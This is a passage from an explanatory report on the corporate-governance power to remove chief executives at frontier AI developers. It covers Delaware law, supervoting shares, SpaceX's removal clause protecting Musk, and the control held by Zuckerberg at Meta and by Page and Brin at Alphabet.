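# Who can remove the chief executive at each frontier AI developer

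## What does it take to remove a chief executive?

In an American corporation, the board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, as Anthropic, the AI developer behind the Claude models, noted in a 2023 description of the ordinary arrangement. Whoever controls the election of directors therefore controls whether the chief executive keeps the job. If the chief executive personally holds most of the votes, no one else has that control.

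Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, differ a great deal in who can remove the chief executive. Some have an ordinary board and thousands of scattered shareholders, while others have a founder with most of the votes. At OpenAI a nonprofit appoints the directors, and at Anthropic a trust elects most of them. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's corporate statute supplies the default rules for most of them. Companies incorporated elsewhere follow the law of that state or country, which can differ in the details.

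### The board's power, and the power over the board

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs its management. Officers, including the chief executive, serve on terms set by the board or the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules. The statute does not require the board to have a reason for dismissing an officer. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, ranks above the bylaws and sets out the classes of shares and who elects directors.

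It also doesn't take many people to remove a chief executive. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can decide. On a nine-member board, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. They have to meet because a board can act in writing only if every director consents, and a chief executive who sits on the board is unlikely to agree.

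The same three directors could not remove the chief executive from the board. Only shareholders can remove a director, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains, citing a 2010 ruling, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. A dismissed chief executive may well still attend and vote at board meetings.

Shareholders cannot normally dismiss a chief executive without going through the board. John Gorman, the majority shareholder of Westech, tried to do so in July 2014. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, Gorman used his votes to change the bylaws so that shareholders could remove and replace officers, and then purported to remove the chief executive, Salamone. The court struck down the bylaw a year later. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) concludes that a majority shareholder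 who wants a different chief executive must first elect a majority of the board and hope that those directors make the change.

Shareholders can change a board by electing new directors at the annual election or by removing directors before their terms end. By default, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any or all directors, with or without cause ("cause" roughly means serious misconduct or neglect of duty).

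Removing a director mid-term takes a majority of all eligible votes, including those not cast. Elections are decided by default by a plurality of the votes present, under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, so the candidates with the most votes win. A shareholder with 40% of the votes would fill every seat at a meeting where holders of 75% turned up, but could not remove a director mid-term without other shareholders' votes. Plurality voting also protects unopposed sitting directors, who win with a single vote however many shareholders withhold theirs.

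Between annual meetings, only the board, or someone whom the charter or bylaws authorise, can call a special meeting of shareholders. But shareholders can also act without a meeting or advance notice by written consent, meaning that holders of enough votes sign a document and deliver it to the company. One person with a majority could do this in an afternoon, while many scattered shareholders would have to organise a campaign.

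### How a charter changes the rules

A staggered board is the best-known departure from the default. The charter or a bylaw divides the directors into two or three groups, and only one group stands for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If nine directors are split into three groups, a shareholder who wins every contested seat gains three seats at the first annual meeting and reaches a majority, with six, only at the second. Until then, a friendly board can keep the chief executive in office despite shareholder opposition.

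Courts have stopped companies from getting similar protection without staggering their boards. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down provisions at Vaalco Energy that allowed directors to be removed only for cause. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016) summarises the ruling as allowing this limit only if a company has a staggered board or cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. According to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), the judge called the statutory removal rules a "legislative statement of what Delaware law permits", which company documents therefore cannot change. In a later case the court struck down a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required two-thirds of the votes to remove a director.

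A good deal of room remains, most of it in the charter:

- It can reserve the dismissal of officers to shareholders. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* points out that Gorman's method failed because he put the power in a bylaw, and that express charter language could have done it.
- It can demand a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action, under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter. Only the same larger vote can then repeal that requirement.
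- It can forbid action by written consent, which leaves shareholders waiting for a meeting.
- It can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause, whatever the other shareholders think.
- It can give some directors more votes than others. Three directors with two votes each outvote four directors with one.

Such terms are harder to remove than to write. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, a significant charter change starts with a board resolution, so shareholders cannot begin the process alone. The change then needs a majority of the votes. Any class of shares whose powers it would weaken also votes separately, so the holders of a privileged class can veto the loss of their privileges.

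Control can also come from a contract, which a share register doesn't show. Venture capital firms usually insist on board seats when they invest in a startup, and Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, list hiring and firing senior management among the powers of those seats. An extreme case is MPower Financing, a student lender that ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders held about a quarter of its common stock. In return for a rescue loan, they obtained a veto over the hiring and firing of managers and the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

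### Why votes and ownership come apart

Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, as charters at technology companies often do. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter permits classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives Facebook and Google as examples of companies whose founders received shares with ten votes each, while the public bought shares with one vote or none. Some charters add a sunset, a rule that ends the extra votes of these "supervoting" shares after a set time or event.

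A little algebra shows how far this goes. Suppose one person owns a fraction *e* of a company's equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. For each share in the company, that person has 10*e* votes and the others have 1 − *e*. The person's part of the total is

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*)

This exceeds one half when 10*e* is greater than 1 − *e*, which means when *e* is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

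| Share of the equity | Share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 42% | 88% |

The formula overstates the founder's voting power if other people also hold ten-vote shares, and understates it if some of the public's shares carry no vote.

Supervoting shares also help a founder keep control as the company raises money, which matters because AI developers need so much of it. If the company doubled its share count by selling new one-vote shares to other people, the founder with 42% of the equity would drop to 21% but still have 73% of the votes. The founder would lose the majority only if the share count grew to more than 4.6 times its original size.

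Selling new stock does not dilute a shareholder whose percentage of the vote is fixed. A charter can provide that a particular share always carries 50.1% of the vote, and Anthropic has issued a share of this kind. The likely legal basis is a rule in the Delaware Code that lets a share's voting power depend on facts outside the charter, provided the charter clearly sets out how. If all the other shareholders together have *V* votes, the special share carries 0.501/0.499 times *V*, or slightly more than *V*. When the company sells new stock, *V* rises and the special share's votes rise with it. How much control this gives the holder depends on which directors the general vote elects, since even 50.1% gives no say over seats that the charter assigns to a different class.

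A controlling holder is a person or body with enough votes to elect or remove most of the board without anyone else's support. Stock exchanges use a related label, "controlled company", which is a useful public sign that somebody already has those votes. Morrison Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018) defines it as a company in which one person, group or other company holds more than 50% of the voting power for directors, and shareholders who have agreed to vote together can count as a group. Such a company need not have a majority of independent directors or an independent pay committee, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*.

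For transactions in which a large shareholder has a conflict of interest, the Delaware Code can treat a person as controlling a company with less than half of the votes. The person must have at least a third of the votes and managerial authority over the business, and together these must give them the same power as a majority of the votes would. A founder who runs the company with 35% of the votes might qualify.

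### Public purposes and parent companies

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty gives the public no power over the chief executive. Shareholders still elect and remove the directors, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, 2% comes to roughly $10 billion. Anthropic said it created a trust because the corporate form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to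 the public.

The form does give directors legal protection. Other shareholders of MPower, itself a public benefit corporation, sued over the rescue loan, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in July 2026. Cooley reports two relevant grounds. Directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, need not seek the highest price when they sell control. The statute also protects a balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The case concerned a financing, but the statutory protection covers any balancing decision. A board that dismissed a successful chief executive for the sake of the company's stated purpose could probably rely on it even if the share price fell, though the directors would still face the same voters at the next election.

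The best-known AI leader at a large company is often not its chief executive. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind as a lab head and answers to Google's chief executive. A chief executive can ordinarily replace a lab head like any other senior manager, without a shareholder vote. The harder question is who can replace the chief executive. A parent company also controls its subsidiary's board, so for a subsidiary such as xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, the first question is who can remove the parent's chief executive.

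### When a power of removal is an effective check

Almost every company has somebody with the formal right to dismiss its chief executive, so that right alone is little evidence of an effective check. In this report, a check is effective only if the person or body holding it can lawfully remove the chief executive (*legal power*), is not under the chief executive's control (*independence*), and can make the removal last (*staying power*).

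Many boards lack independence from the chief executive. In an invented example, Larkspur AI has seven directors: its founder and chief executive, Dana Reyes, and six respected outsiders with no business ties to her. The bylaws let a majority of the board dismiss the chief executive at any time. Reyes owns 20% of the equity, but her shares carry ten votes each, which gives her 71% of the votes. On Monday four of the outsiders vote to dismiss her, and the dismissal is valid. On Tuesday she signs a written consent that removes all four from the board. By default the remaining directors fill vacancies, so Reyes and the two outsiders who did not vote against her appoint four new directors, and the new board gives Reyes her job back. Larkspur's board has the legal power to remove its chief executive, but it is not independent of her, because she can remove the directors whenever she likes. Most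 directors in that position would expect to be removed and so would never vote to dismiss her.

This is a stricter idea of independence than the one lawyers use. When Delaware courts examine a transaction for conflicts of interest, the fact that an interested person chose or voted for a director is not, by itself, evidence that the director lacks independence. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether directors can judge a deal honestly, but much less reassuring for deciding whether they can dismiss the person who put them on the board.

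A chief executive who owns no shares can still be hard to remove if employees would leave in protest, or if investors and business partners would oppose the board. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it in November 2023, but he was back as chief executive five days later.

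## Can anyone remove Elon Musk at xAI or Mark Zuckerberg at Meta?

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg could each overcome an attempt by the board to remove him without help from employees or investors, because each holds most of the votes at his company. Meta's board could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the directors and take the job back. The board of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could not dismiss Musk without his consent, because SpaceX's charter requires the approval of a class of shares that he controls.

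### How xAI came under SpaceX's charter

xAI develops the Grok models. In March 2025 it acquired the owner of X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus. Musk controlled all three businesses, so the mergers moved xAI from one Musk company to another.

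SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June 2026. It sold about 556 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), which quotes the final prospectus. SpaceX said it planned to spend some of the money on more computing capacity for AI.

The question for xAI is therefore who can remove the chief executive of its parent, SpaceX. Musk holds that post and is also chief technical officer and chairman. Anyone who runs the AI unit day to day answers to him, so replacing that person would leave Musk in charge.

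SpaceX converted from a Delaware corporation to a Texas one in February 2024, so Delaware's statute no longer governs it. But its charter (called a "certificate of formation" in Texas) uses many of the same devices.

### The removal clause

Under Article VIII of SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, which the company's finance chief signed on 15 June 2026, Musk "shall serve" as chairman and chief executive as long as he is willing. Removing him from either post, or from the board, requires a majority of the votes of the Class B shares, counted separately, as well as any approval the board must give.

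Investors in the public offering bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk and a small group of insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten. The two classes vote together on most matters, but only Class B votes count towards removing Musk.

The voting figures in the draft prospectus imply that Musk holds at least 82% of Class B. His Class B shares carry 81.1% of all votes and his Class A shares another 1.3%, which leaves 17.6% for everyone else. Even if all of those remaining votes came from Class B shares, Musk would hold 81.1 of every 98.7 Class B votes. His true share must be higher, because the public's Class A shares carry some of the 17.6%.

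The clause gives Musk a veto over his own removal, but the board formally keeps its role, because the charter requires the Class B vote "in addition to" the board's approval. *Reading SpaceX's S-1*, a blog analysis of the filing, instead describes the power to dismiss Musk as having passed entirely from the board to Class B.

Boards normally keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive even when a founder's supervoting shares carry most of the votes, according to governance experts cited in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who studies corporate governance, told Reuters that SpaceX's provision was "not common".

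Musk also controls who sits on the board. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and can remove those directors at any time without cause. Wang reported for Reuters in April that the board had nine members, which would mean Class B holders elect five. Class A and Class B holders together elect the other four, and Musk has a majority in that vote too. He can elect or remove directors by written consent, without calling a meeting.

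The separate right to five seats gives Musk no extra control while he holds over 80% of all the votes. If he sold enough shares to lose his overall majority, he would still choose most of the board as long as he held most of Class B.

The directors cannot repeal the clause without Musk's consent, because any change to Article VIII needs a Class B majority. They also cannot dilute his share of the class, because the charter voids any issue of new Class B shares to anyone except Musk and the relatives, trusts and other recipients it permits. They could in principle create preferred shares with enough votes to outvote him in a general ballot, but those votes would not count in the Class B ballot. The clause does not stop them from leaving Musk his titles and giving the AI unit to somebody else, but he could replace them the same day and reverse the decision.

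Musk can of course resign, as he did from Tesla's chairmanship in 2018 under a settlement with the US securities regulator.

### Why reports of Musk's votes differ

Press reports have put Musk's share of the votes anywhere from 79% to 85%, mostly because they date from different stages of the listing.

- **79%** comes from April. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave this figure, along with about 42% of the equity, a month before SpaceX released its registration statement on 20 May.
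- **85.1%** comes from that registration statement, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported, and describes the position before the offering.
- **82.4%** is the final prospectus's figure for the position immediately after the offering. It falls to 82.3% if the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, used their option to buy more in full. Either way, about 82% is the best figure for the time of the listing.

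The new shares account for only roughly one percentage point of the fall from 85.1%, because SpaceX sold 556 million one-vote shares, while Musk's Class B shares carry tens of billions of votes. The two percentages probably also differ in what they count, such as whether they include options that Musk had not yet exercised.

A June letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other asset owners, mistakenly states that Musk's share of the votes rises from 85.1% to 88.4% through the offering. Selling one-vote shares to other people cannot raise his share, and the front page of the draft prospectus that the letter cites gives 82.4%.

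The differences between these figures don't affect whether Musk can be removed. He would have the same control with 55% of the votes if he also held most of the Class B shares.

### What investors objected to, and the case for the clause

Three large public investors objected to SpaceX's terms before the company had published them. On 13 May CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk and two of his deputies. They relied on press reports of the filing, all of which proved accurate on the provisions the letter criticised, according to *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026). The investors called the arrangement the most favourable to management ever brought to American markets at such a scale, and pointed out that Musk could lose his job only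 by voting against himself.

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include funds with about $5.2 trillion in assets, asked SpaceX on 9 June to give every share one vote (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Failing that, it wanted the unequal voting rights to expire within seven years unless the holders of each share class agreed to extend them. It also asked for a substantially independent board, with either an independent chair or a lead independent director who had real powers. SpaceX had said it would use the exemptions open to controlled companies.

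The letters also covered shareholder lawsuits, another way to put pressure on a chief executive. SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, to mandatory arbitration, and bar class actions. Only a shareholder with at least 3% of the shares can sue the directors on the company's behalf. Tully valued such a stake at $45 billion or more and thought Musk, the likely defendant, might be the only person with enough shares to sue.

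Even asking for a vote is difficult. To put a proposal to a meeting, a shareholder must have held $1 million worth of shares, or 3% of the company's shares, for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% of the votes combined, so none of them can meet the last requirement without soliciting Musk.

Governance experts from Harvard Law School asked whether Musk, at age 84, would still be the best person to lead SpaceX, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life*. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, said she could not see where accountability would come from.

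Despite the letters, SpaceX kept the full clause in the charter it adopted six days after the Council wrote, and that charter sets no time limit on the Class B votes.

Musk's argument has to be inferred from what he has said about Tesla, where he held a far smaller share of the vote. Semafor noted when the filing came out that he had complained of not having enough say there. The implied defence is that a founder with a long and expensive plan should not have to keep winning over shareholders to carry it out. The Council accepted part of this in its letter, saying that founder-led companies can create substantial value.

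A better defence is that nobody had to buy the shares. Investors put in $75 billion even though the filing warned that Musk's control would "limit or preclude" their influence. That is a reasonable answer to a shareholder who later complains about having no vote, but a weaker one to other people xAI's models might affect, since they were never offered a choice.

### Meta's board can dismiss Zuckerberg, but not for long

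Meta has the more usual arrangement for a founder. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg has about 60.6% of the votes on 13.4% of the equity, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. A founder with that much equity would have almost exactly that share of the votes if he held nearly all of the Class B shares. His holding in Meta's April 2026 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, works out slightly higher, at about 60.8% of the votes.

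Meta is a Delaware corporation with no equivalent of SpaceX's removal clause, so its board can dismiss the chief executive in the ordinary way. All twelve board members stand for election every year. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) classes everyone on the board except Zuckerberg as independent, including Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director. Formally, this board is much stronger than the one SpaceX is required to have.

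But Zuckerberg can elect every one of those directors by himself. If they dismissed him, he could vote them all out at the next annual meeting, or sooner under Delaware's default rule on mid-term removal, and the new directors could reappoint him. Like the board of the fictional Larkspur AI, Meta's board has the legal power to remove its chief executive but is not independent of him.

The Meta board's power to dismiss Zuckerberg might still have some use. To keep his job, he would have to overrule the directors publicly, and he could lose employees, investors or political support by doing so. He might decide not to fight. At SpaceX, the directors could only resign or announce that they wanted Musk to go.

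### How Meta's other shareholders vote

Outside shareholders at Meta regularly propose equal voting rights and are outvoted. The 2026 proposal asked the board to move to one vote per share, preferably by phasing out Class B's special rights within seven years, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in the shareholder resolution database of PRI, an investor network. At the 27 May meeting, it received 1.31 billion votes for and 3.65 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

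Zuckerberg's own shares account for 3.42 billion of the votes against. Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* (2026), a newsletter analysis, subtracts Zuckerberg's votes from the side the board recommended to estimate how other shareholders voted.

| Item at the 2026 meeting | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for all shares | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
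| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Re-elect Mark Zuckerberg as director | 93.6% | 79.4% |
| Re-elect John Elkann as director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

The method assumes that Zuckerberg followed the board's recommendations. He must have done so on the equal-voting proposal, because the votes in favour came to less than half of his own. The result is not new, as supporters of the proposal put outside backing at 84% in 2024, according to PRI. The 2026 ballot had no proposal for an independent chair.

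Most votes from outside shareholders went against Meta director John Elkann, who had missed more board and committee meetings than most of his colleagues, but he kept his seat. Outside shareholders therefore cannot remove even an unpopular ordinary director without Zuckerberg's help.

Yet nearly four-fifths of the same outside votes went to Zuckerberg. Most of Meta's other shareholders would like the power to remove him, but in May 2026 they did not want to use it. He would still have won comfortably if every share had carried one vote.

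Meta's board opposed the equal-voting proposal, arguing that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term and that the board already provides independent oversight. The proposal was only a request. Changing the charter would require a board resolution and then separate approval by Class B shareholders, and Zuckerberg could block the change at either step.

### Did Meta's autumn 2026 share plan change his majority?

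Meta's plan to raise up to $95 billion leaves Zuckerberg's majority intact. The company decided in late 2025 that it needed outside money for AI, and it expected to spend $135 billion to $140 billion on capital projects in 2026. Selling Class A shares would have diluted his votes. For years Meta had bought back enough stock to more than offset such dilution, which helped raise his share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. But by October 2026, it had gone four quarters without buying any.

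On 21 October Meta announced a new Class C share with no votes. Every shareholder is to receive one Class C share for each share they already hold, and Meta will be able to use more of them to pay staff, buy companies and raise money. Five days later it set out the fundraising:

- About $35 billion comes from Class A shares and preferred shares that later convert into common stock, according to Reuters' *Meta to raise up to $95 billion in equity* (2026). The Class A part is $22.5 billion, by Meta's own announcement.
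- Up to about $60 billion more would come from Class C shares. Meta had not agreed terms for these sales and did not expect them to begin before 2027, as EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) reported.

The Class C sales cannot affect Zuckerberg's share of the votes, and the rest will barely reduce it. Gerut, citing a Meta filing, reports that the company could have raised about $700 billion in ordinary equity before he lost his majority. The $35 billion is a twentieth of that. Even if all of it ended up as one-vote shares, his share of the votes would fall only from 60.6% to roughly 60%.

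Class C matters more in the long run, because it removes the $700 billion limit. SpaceX has the same option, since its charter authorises 10 billion non-voting shares.

The new shares also let Zuckerberg sell some of his stock without losing votes. He wanted to keep control while funding his philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and preparing for a possible California wealth tax. He can sell a fifth of his Class C shares freely. The rest are "stapled", so for each one he sells he must also give up a voting share by selling or converting it. Selling all the unstapled shares, about a tenth of his total stake, would cut his equity from 13.4% to about 12% and leave his votes unchanged.

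The negotiations show how much influence Meta's directors have in practice. A committee that included Kimmitt and the DoorDash chief executive Tony Xu, a friend of Zuckerberg's, bargained with him for months. Zuckerberg told directors he might leave California. At one point the committee discussed resigning if the two sides could not agree.

The final terms limit how far he can separate his wealth from his votes, so the directors seem to have had some bargaining power. But the threat they considered was to resign, which is natural for directors who cannot realistically remove him.

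### What a sale, death or incapacity would change

At both companies, a supervoting share normally becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it. Zuckerberg can sell less than Musk before losing his majority. By the April 2026 figures, he would lose it after selling about a third of his Class B shares. He might still win most elections with 45% of the votes, since many shareholders never vote, but a determined opposition could beat him.

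Musk could sell far more without losing control. Based on the prospectus figures, he would keep a majority of all the votes until he had sold about 73% of his Class B shares. He would keep his majority within Class B, which gives him control of the removal clause and most of the board seats, until he had sold at least 78%. He has also agreed with the underwriters not to sell any shares for 366 days after the date of the prospectus, until mid-June 2027.

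Musk's control of the Class B shares may grow over time. When other insiders sell theirs to the public, those shares convert to Class A, so Musk holds a larger portion of the remaining Class B without buying any. The right to elect 51% of the board lasts as long as one Class B share exists, so the last remaining holder could, in theory, choose five of nine directors with a single share.

Musk could also lose control, without anyone voting on it, by defaulting on a large enough loan secured by his shares. He may pledge Class B shares as security and go on voting them, but if he failed to repay and the lender seized the shares, they would normally convert to Class A.

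Musk's death would leave the chief executive's job vacant but would not end the special votes. The SpaceX charter lets Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to a spouse, former spouse, parent, sibling, child or more distant descendant, or to a trust for their benefit, and those heirs can pass the shares on in the same way. Together, the heirs would elect most of the board. If Musk divided the shares among many heirs, control might not rest with any one of them, and they would have to agree on a successor.

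The removal clause protects only "the Founder", defined as Musk, so his heirs would not inherit its protection. A board could dismiss a child of his who became chief executive, but it would answer to whichever relatives held most of the Class B shares.

If Zuckerberg died, Meta's board would choose the new chief executive. Who controlled the board after that would depend on what happened to his Class B shares. If they kept their ten votes each, whoever voted them would take over his majority. If they all converted, his estate would have about 13% of the votes, and Meta would have no controlling shareholder.

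The difference between the two companies would matter most if Musk or Zuckerberg were incapacitated. If an accident left Zuckerberg alive but unable to work or communicate, Meta's directors could appoint a permanent replacement that day. Whoever had authority to vote his shares could later object, but would have little reason to.

SpaceX's charter has no procedure for this case. Its directors could ask somebody to run the company temporarily, but Musk would remain chairman and chief executive until a Class B majority removed him. That decision would fall to whoever could lawfully vote his shares, perhaps a trustee or a court-appointed guardian. But handing voting control to someone outside the permitted group can itself convert the shares to Class A. If a court decided that this had happened, the few other insiders who hold Class B shares would decide whether to remove him.

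## Who can remove the people who run AI at Google, Microsoft and Amazon?

The chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Amazon can each replace the person who runs AI at their company without asking shareholders. None of the three has voting power close to Musk's or Zuckerberg's, so others can replace them. At Google, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can do so because together they hold a majority of the votes. At Microsoft and Amazon, no one holds close to a majority, and the board answers to a large, dispersed group of shareholders.

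| Company | Lab head | Chief executive | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Koray Kavukcuoglu, appointed August 2026 | Sundar Pichai | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Satya Nadella | Scattered shareholders |
| Amazon | Peter DeSantis, appointed December 2025 | Andy Jassy | Scattered shareholders |

### How Google changed its lab head

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, no longer runs it. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the change on 5 August 2026. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), and the lab no longer has its own chief executive.

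It is unclear how much Hassabis wanted this. Cai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, that he had handed management of Gemini, Google's main family of models, to deputies soon after the project began in 2023. In 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu a second post as Google's chief AI architect, and some of the lab's other leaders then lost influence. By August Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, so Pichai had given him most of the job before giving him the title.

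The reasons seem to have been mainly commercial. Gemini had fallen behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, especially at coding, and Google had delayed its next flagship version. Cai also reports that Hassabis had resisted some projects that might have brought in revenue, although his allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. At a staff meeting the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move out of the lab and into Google's corporate structure. DeepMind's founders had once spent years seeking legal independence from Google without success, and the lab now has less autonomy than at any time since Google bought it in 2014.

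Shareholders did not vote on these changes, and most of the lab's staff learned of them when the public did. Hassabis's new title also gives him no power over Pichai, because he chairs a unit inside the company and has no seat on Alphabet's board.

The main practical limit on replacing a lab head is that researchers can leave. Google had already lost Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. On the day of the reshuffle, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving to start a company. Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5%.

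### Who can remove Pichai?

Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, so the relevant board is Alphabet's. Its ten members all stand for election every year. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists seven as independent, including the chair, John Hennessy. The other three are Pichai and the founders, Page and Brin. The independent directors could dismiss Pichai without the founders' support, but the founders could then vote them out.

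Alphabet has three classes of shares:

| Class | Votes per share | Shares in issue | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (publicly traded) | 1 | About 5.8 billion | 41% |
| B (founders and other insiders) | 10 | About 0.84 billion | 59% |
| C (publicly traded) | 0 | Roughly 5.5 billion | None |

Page and Brin together held 52.7% of the votes at the time of the June 2026 annual meeting. They own less than 11% of the company, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, which rounds their votes to 52%. Their share of the votes at a meeting is larger because some shareholders don't vote. Holders of 91.3% of the votes took part in 2026, so the founders had nearly 58% of the votes present.

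Class C shares carry no votes, so Alphabet can issue more of them without diluting this majority. It pays its staff in Class C shares, and in 2026 shareholders approved another 200 million for that purpose. Alphabet also sold shares to investors in 2026, which lowered Class B's portion of the votes only from 58.9% to 58.8%. Meta announced a non-voting class for similar reasons in October 2026, more than a decade after Google created its own.

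Alphabet's other shareholders can register opposition to Page and Brin but cannot outvote them. A proposal for one vote per share, phased in over seven years, got about 31% of the vote in 2026. If Page and Brin both opposed it, roughly three-quarters of the other votes were in favour. At the previous board election, Page received 80.9% support and Brin 98.0%, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting*. If both founders voted for Page, more than 40% of the other votes went against him.

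Alphabet requires directors to win a majority of the votes present, which is stricter than Delaware's default. But a sitting director who falls short is only expected to offer to resign, and the board can refuse. Directors whom the founders support always win a majority.

Pichai therefore faces an effective check in the sense used here, because Page and Brin can lawfully have him removed, he does not control them, and nobody could reverse their decision. They can also keep him in office even if every other shareholder wants him gone.

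Cai reports that Brin has no executive title but has used his standing as co-founder to push Google's resources towards particular projects. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. In April 2026 Brin told hundreds of employees that the lab had to move faster, and one of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. If this is a guide, Brin would be more likely to use his power to remove a chief executive who slowed down over safety than one who took too many risks. Page's views on this are harder to find.

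### What if Page and Brin disagree, or one of them sells?

Neither founder has control by himself, since each has roughly a quarter of the votes. If they took opposite sides over Pichai, their votes would roughly cancel out, and the remaining 47% would decide the outcome. Most of those votes belong to Class A investors, while other insiders with Class B shares hold about 6% of all votes. Pichai would need only about half of that 47% to keep his job.

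A disagreement between the founders would probably begin on the board, where each has one of ten votes. While the founders agree, the other directors have little reason to defy them. If the founders split, the other directors could choose for themselves and expect outside shareholders to decide who was right.

The founders would also lose their joint majority if they sold a small part of their stock, because Class B shares, as at Meta, lose their extra votes when their owner sells them. Based on the 2026 figures, Page and Brin would fall below half of the votes after selling about 70 million of their roughly 750 million Class B shares, or about 9%. Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his Class B shares before losing his majority at Meta.

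Alphabet's founders are in no hurry to give up their votes. In February 2026 Sergey Brin gave away 437,500 Class A shares and the same number of Class C shares, according to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). Those shares carried about 0.003% of Alphabet's votes.

If one founder sold all his shares, the other would hold about 35% of the votes, up from his current portion, because the sold shares would drop from ten votes each to one and reduce the total number of votes. He would be by far the largest voter and would often get his way, but the other shareholders could outvote him if enough of them voted together.

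The situation would also change if a founder became chief executive again. Page was Alphabet's chief executive until Pichai succeeded him in December 2019. If he returned, he would be about as hard to remove as Zuckerberg as long as Brin supported him, but otherwise he would have to win over other shareholders.

### Microsoft's chain has no founder at the end

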